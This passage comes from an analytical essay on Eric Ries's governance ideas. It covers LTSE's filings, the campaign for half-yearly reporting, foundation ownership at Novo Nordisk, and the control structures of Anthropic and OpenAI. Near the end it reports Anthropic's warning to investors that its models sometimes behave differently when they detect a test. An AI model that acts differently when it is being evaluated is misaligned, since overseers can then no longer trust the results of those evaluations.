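LTSE's filings support this view. It had offered its companies free software to help them understand their shareholders. In a filing of 31 December 2025, it dropped the product because no listed company used it or had expressed any interest, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2026). LTSE replaced it with a programme of online meetings with investors and a set of market reports, each of which it valued at $150,000 a year. It said it needed services comparable to those of the much larger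 NYSE and Nasdaq to attract and keep companies.

The Long-Term Stock Exchange claims that listing helps companies. Its case study of Asana reports that the company's "long-term investor quality" has risen by 177 percent since it joined, far more than that of comparable companies. The exchange devised this score and calculated it partly from its own data. Even if the score is sound, one company's improvement cannot show that listing caused it, because Asana might have attracted the same investors anyway.

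None of this shows that the original design would have failed. Strict limits on pay and extra votes for long-term shareholders might have changed how companies behave, or might have deterred more of them from listing. Ries's own method would be to test the design with real companies, but the SEC's review and IEX's withdrawal ended the effort before any company could list under the rules.

### The campaign for half-yearly reports

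On 30 September 2025, LTSE asked the SEC to let all public companies publish full financial reports every six months instead of every three. President Donald Trump had endorsed the idea two weeks earlier. Harts signed the request, titled *Petition for Rulemaking to Amend Quarterly Reporting Requirements* (2025).

US companies currently file a report after each of the first three quarters and a longer one after the full year. Under the petition, a company could either keep reporting quarterly or file only a mid-year report and the annual one. It would still have to disclose major events promptly. According to the petition, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan already use half-yearly reports.

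The petition's main evidence on managers is a 2005 survey. According to the petition, 80 percent of the chief financial officers surveyed would give up long-term projects such as research to avoid missing a quarterly target. The survey supports Ries's view that targets distort decisions, but it does not show that fewer reports would help, because a manager can also cut research to meet a six-month target.

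The petition also cites an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that the US economy would have produced another $1 trillion and more than five million jobs over 14 years if all public companies had behaved like the long-term ones. That figure depends on the assumption that other companies could have matched the long-term group's results by copying its behaviour. It also does not measure how much of the difference comes from quarterly reports.

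The cost argument is more direct. The finance chief of Daktronics, a maker of electronic displays, told the SEC in 2019 that each quarterly report took more than 1,000 hours and cost $100,000. Dropping two reports a year would save such a company about $200,000. That is a small saving for Daktronics, whose market value LTSE puts at over $1 billion, but it could matter more to a small company.

Quarterly reports also differ from quarterly earnings forecasts, which set a target that investors will judge the company against. The IEX proposal would have limited these forecasts to one a year, but the petition would not limit them. One article the petition cites in support is about companies that stopped giving quarterly forecasts, which any company can already do without a change in the law.

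Under the change, investors could wait up to three months longer to learn that sales were weakening, because a gradual decline may not count as an event the company must disclose at once. Executives would know in the meantime, and so might anyone they talked to. Long-term investors need this information too, because they must judge whether a company's plan is working. Ries's method for startups relies on frequent measurement for the same reason.

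On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed a rule on half-yearly reporting (file number S7-2026-15) and opened it to public comment. Filing requirements will not change unless the SEC adopts a final rule. If it does, companies will be able to report less often without joining LTSE.

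## Corporate governance, Incorruptible and AI companies

LTSE could set rules only for companies that chose to list there, and few did. But a company's charter, the legal document that sets out its purpose and its shareholders' rights, applies wherever its shares trade. Ries's later work focuses on charters and on who holds the votes.

Ries presents this as a correction to his first book. In *I wrote the playbook that built Big Tech* (2026), an excerpt from *Incorruptible*, he admits that he had taught founders to build something worth protecting but not how to protect it. He describes a gathering of nearly a thousand people in honour of a founder who had lost his job after years of pressure to put the share price first. The guests included people the founder had fired, but nobody invited the board. Ries names neither the founder nor the company, so readers cannot find out the directors'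 side.

The excerpt also describes a scientist, "The Professor", who was starting a company to design medicines with AI. The same technology could design poisons, and the researchers he hoped to hire asked what would happen if investors replaced him with someone careless. He assumed he would have control as chief executive. Ries told him he was about to lock himself into the future he feared, and they changed the plan over the following weeks.

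### Financial gravity

Ries uses the term "financial gravity" for the pressure that pulls successful companies away from their founding purpose. It can build up without anyone meaning to betray the company. Venture funds usually have about ten years to return their investors' money, so they need their successful companies to go public or find a buyer. Once a company is public, fund managers compare its shares with others they could own, and much of its executives' pay depends on the share price.

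Ries argues that adopting protections against this pressure always seems premature until it is too late to do so. At the start, the founders own all the shares and can write almost any charter, but the company may not have a product yet, and legal work to protect it seems a waste of money. The lean startup method encourages this attitude because founders who follow it put off whatever does not help them learn about customers.

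Founders who want to change the charter later need other people to agree. In Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, a charter change normally needs the approval of the board and a majority of the votes, and venture investors often negotiate a veto as well. If the founders sell 20 percent of the company in each funding round, they own 51 percent after three rounds and 41 percent after four, so they may lose their majority just as the company becomes valuable.

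Ries also says that only 20 percent of founders are still chief executive three years after an IPO. The figure probably comes from *Do Founders Control Start-Up Firms that Go Public?* (2020), in which the law professors Brian Broughman and Jesse Fried studied about 18,000 startups. Among the companies that reached an IPO, 60 percent had already replaced their founder as chief executive. Half of the remaining founders were still in the job three years later, which leaves 20 percent.

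Three-quarters of the missing founders were therefore gone before their companies went public, so pressure from the stock market cannot have removed them. The figure includes founders who left willingly and does not measure whether their companies later changed purpose, but it does show that the Professor was wrong to count on staying in charge.

### Remedies

Ries mainly criticizes shareholder primacy, the view that a company should be run above all for its shareholders' financial benefit. Delaware law partly requires this. In *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, the state's Court of Chancery held in July 2026 that directors of an ordinary corporation must aim solely at stockholder wealth, while directors of a public benefit corporation must also consider other people's interests (Gadinis 2026).

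A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside profit. This status protects directors who reject a profitable but harmful plan, though it does little to make them reject one. Only shareholders, not customers, employees or the general public, can sue if the directors neglect the purpose, and they need at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Since 2020, a simple majority of the votes has been enough to end the status, unless the charter requires more.

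Ries therefore recommends what he calls mission-protective provisions, charter and ownership terms that make a company's founding purpose hard to abandon. A charter could require a two-thirds vote to change the purpose, or the consent of an outside body that would gain nothing from the change. He also proposes an oath for directors, which might influence a conscientious director but does not by itself give anyone the power to remove one who breaks it. Ownership by a foundation or trust goes furthest, because it gives the deciding votes to people who cannot keep the profits.

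The objection to tenure voting applies here too, because terms that stop greedy shareholders from changing a company also stop sensible ones from replacing bad managers. A founder with permanent control can abandon the company's purpose as easily as an investor can.

Investors tolerate such terms more than the Professor feared. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on companies with more than one class of shares. These companies made up 41 percent of US IPOs in 2025, up from about 10 percent over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with such structures have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Founders with a strong company can evidently get these terms, but the returns do not show that the terms help,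 because promising companies can more easily insist on them.

### Novo Nordisk

Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, is a large and old example of foundation ownership. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a charity that funds research, owns about 28 percent of the company's shares but has about 77 percent of the votes. Most of its shares carry ten times as many votes as those the public can buy. The foundation's articles forbid it to sell these high-vote shares, so a rival could not gain control of the company even by buying every share on the market.

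The foundation can therefore support research that takes decades to produce results. It must also keep Novo Nordisk commercially sound, and its grants depend partly on the company's profits.

In 2025 the foundation used its power over Novo Nordisk. The company was losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and its share price had fallen by more than half since mid-2024. In May the company announced that its chief executive would leave, and his successor cut about 9,000 jobs. The foundation then wanted to replace more directors, and sooner, than the board would accept. In October the chair and six other directors announced that they would leave. The foundation's chair, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, took over as the company's chair.

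The other shareholders could not have outvoted the foundation even if they had all backed the departing directors. The foundation's defenders can say that a committed owner stepped in when the company needed it. Still, foundation ownership did not free Novo Nordisk from financial pressure, and it left the response to a few people whom the other shareholders could not remove.

A single success also cannot show that the structure works. Ries's case in *Incorruptible* relies heavily on examples, and a book about companies that lasted can easily miss those that adopted the same protections and failed. The best way to address this is to compare whole groups of companies. Steen Thomsen and colleagues did so for Denmark in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) and found that foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than others.

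This is better evidence than any one company's history, but it does not remove the problem. Founders tend to give foundations businesses that are already doing well and might have survived under any owner. Survival also does not show that a company has kept to its purpose, which is much harder to measure.

### Answer.AI and the advice to Anthropic

Ries has co-founded one AI company, Answer.AI, which he launched in December 2023 with Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the free machine-learning course fast.ai. The small research laboratory had $10 million from the venture firm Decibel and set out to make useful products from existing research instead of building ever larger models. In March 2024 it released a way to adapt a language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on two gaming graphics cards, which had normally required data-centre hardware.

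Ries's writing on AI, however, is about who controls the companies. It does not cover technical alignment, the problem of making a model behave as its developers intend. Good directors can delay the release of a model they believe is dangerous, but they depend on engineers to find the danger and fix it.

By his own account, Ries advised Anthropic's founders on how to protect the company's purpose. It is unclear which parts of Anthropic's structure, if any, came from him, but the structure closely resembles what he recommends. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and a separate trust chooses most of its directors.

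### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. It has seats for five trustees, who cannot have a financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic, existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company.

The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust would at first choose one of five directors, then two, and finally three, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones. By October 2026 the board had seven seats, and the trust could fill four.

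The trust can have the right to choose most of Anthropic's directors without having a majority on the board. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) noted on 7 October that one of the trust's four seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and under the charter then in force the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. The trustees could restore their majority by filling the seat.

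Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors, on 26 October 2026. The offering gave the founders new voting rights. The table shows how the share classes differ.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
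| F | The seven co-founders, through one jointly owned share | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through one share | Elects a majority of directors | No |

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the founders also use their share to fill the board seats that the trust does not. They need a majority among themselves to vote it. If they cannot reach one, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it.

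By Lichtenberg's figures, each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company but can outvote all other shareholders on general matters. They would keep that power even after giving away 80 percent of their equity, as each has pledged to do. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* described the purpose of the extra votes as protection from outside shareholders. Anthropic's leaders had not had such votes before.

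### Can the trust withstand investors?

Early doubts were mainly about whether shareholders could abolish the trust. Anthropic had said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. AI Lab Watch objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the company had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The trust agreement was still not public in October 2026, as loops pointed out.

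The IPO terms partly address this objection. Public investors cannot elect any director the founders oppose, and Anthropic warns them that their votes will generally not affect the result. A fund that wants faster profits therefore cannot take over the board, though it can sell its shares.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Both groups know the company well and may care about its purpose more than outsiders do, but they also have a great deal of money at stake. At the IPO price of $83, reported by the Associated Press, each founder's Class A shares were worth about $20 billion, or $4 billion after the pledged gifts. Financial gravity could therefore act on the people who are supposed to resist it.

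Mowshowitz expects the trust to take charge once enough founders have left, but he regards it as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its four current members are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Paul Christiano, an original trustee and a leading alignment researcher, left in 2024. The current trustees have experience of running and advising institutions, but would need outside help to judge a technical dispute about whether a model is safe.

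No public example yet exists of the trust overruling Anthropic's management or investors. Anthropic has kept to its principles when doing so put it at a disadvantage. It held back its most capable model in 2026, and it clashed with the US government over Anthropic's ban on uses such as mass surveillance, but the founders favoured both decisions. The real test of the trust would be a profitable plan that the founders and employees support and the trustees oppose.

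### The comparison with OpenAI

Ries contrasts Anthropic with OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole organisation and had no duty to maximise investors' returns. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because it no longer trusted him to be candid with it.

Altman's dismissal lasted five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire them. Many employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

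OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they had to reinstate him because staff threatened to leave and the company could not function without them. This supports Ries's view that a stated purpose is not enough. It should also worry supporters of Anthropic's trust, because Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, whatever its charter says.

The formal contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic has also become less sharp. In October 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the equity and kept the right to appoint and remove all the corporation's directors. On paper, this gives it more power than Anthropic's trust, which appoints only a majority of directors. But almost the same people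 sat on the boards of the foundation and the corporation, which makes the foundation a weak check. Anthropic's trustees are a separate group and own no equity.

In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper whose author judged Anthropic's model better but did not think it had resolved the conflict between purpose and profit. One difference the paper identified was that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors holds a termination power. A critic of OpenAI told Fortune that if the structure hurt the company's IPO, OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax the 2025 agreement. Both companies' protections therefore depend partly on whether someone can renegotiate them when a lot of money is at stake.

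### Independent checks on AI companies

Gadinis argues that Anthropic's structure can protect the company's promises but cannot fulfil them by itself, and that the structure's weak point is monitoring. Insiders at Enron and Lehman Brothers knew of serious problems long before outsiders did. Anthropic warns investors that its models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test, and that its monitoring does not cover every use. Trustees who hear only from management cannot easily tell when to replace a director. Gadinis notes that Anthropic is working on an evaluator.

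LTSE has proposed a way to supply such information. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) carried the exchange's announcement on 1 December. Companies would undergo an independent examination of their AI risk policies and safeguards every year, with public reporting on them. The proposal goes further than Rule 14.425, which requires no independent examination. The examination's usefulness would depend heavily on who chooses and pays the examiner, and on whether the examiner can test models or only read documents.

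It is unclear whether Ries had any part in the proposal. Its reach may be small, because none of the three companies listed on LTSE is a major AI developer. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. If the proposal takes the form of a listing standard, it would apply to Anthropic only if the company also listed on LTSE.
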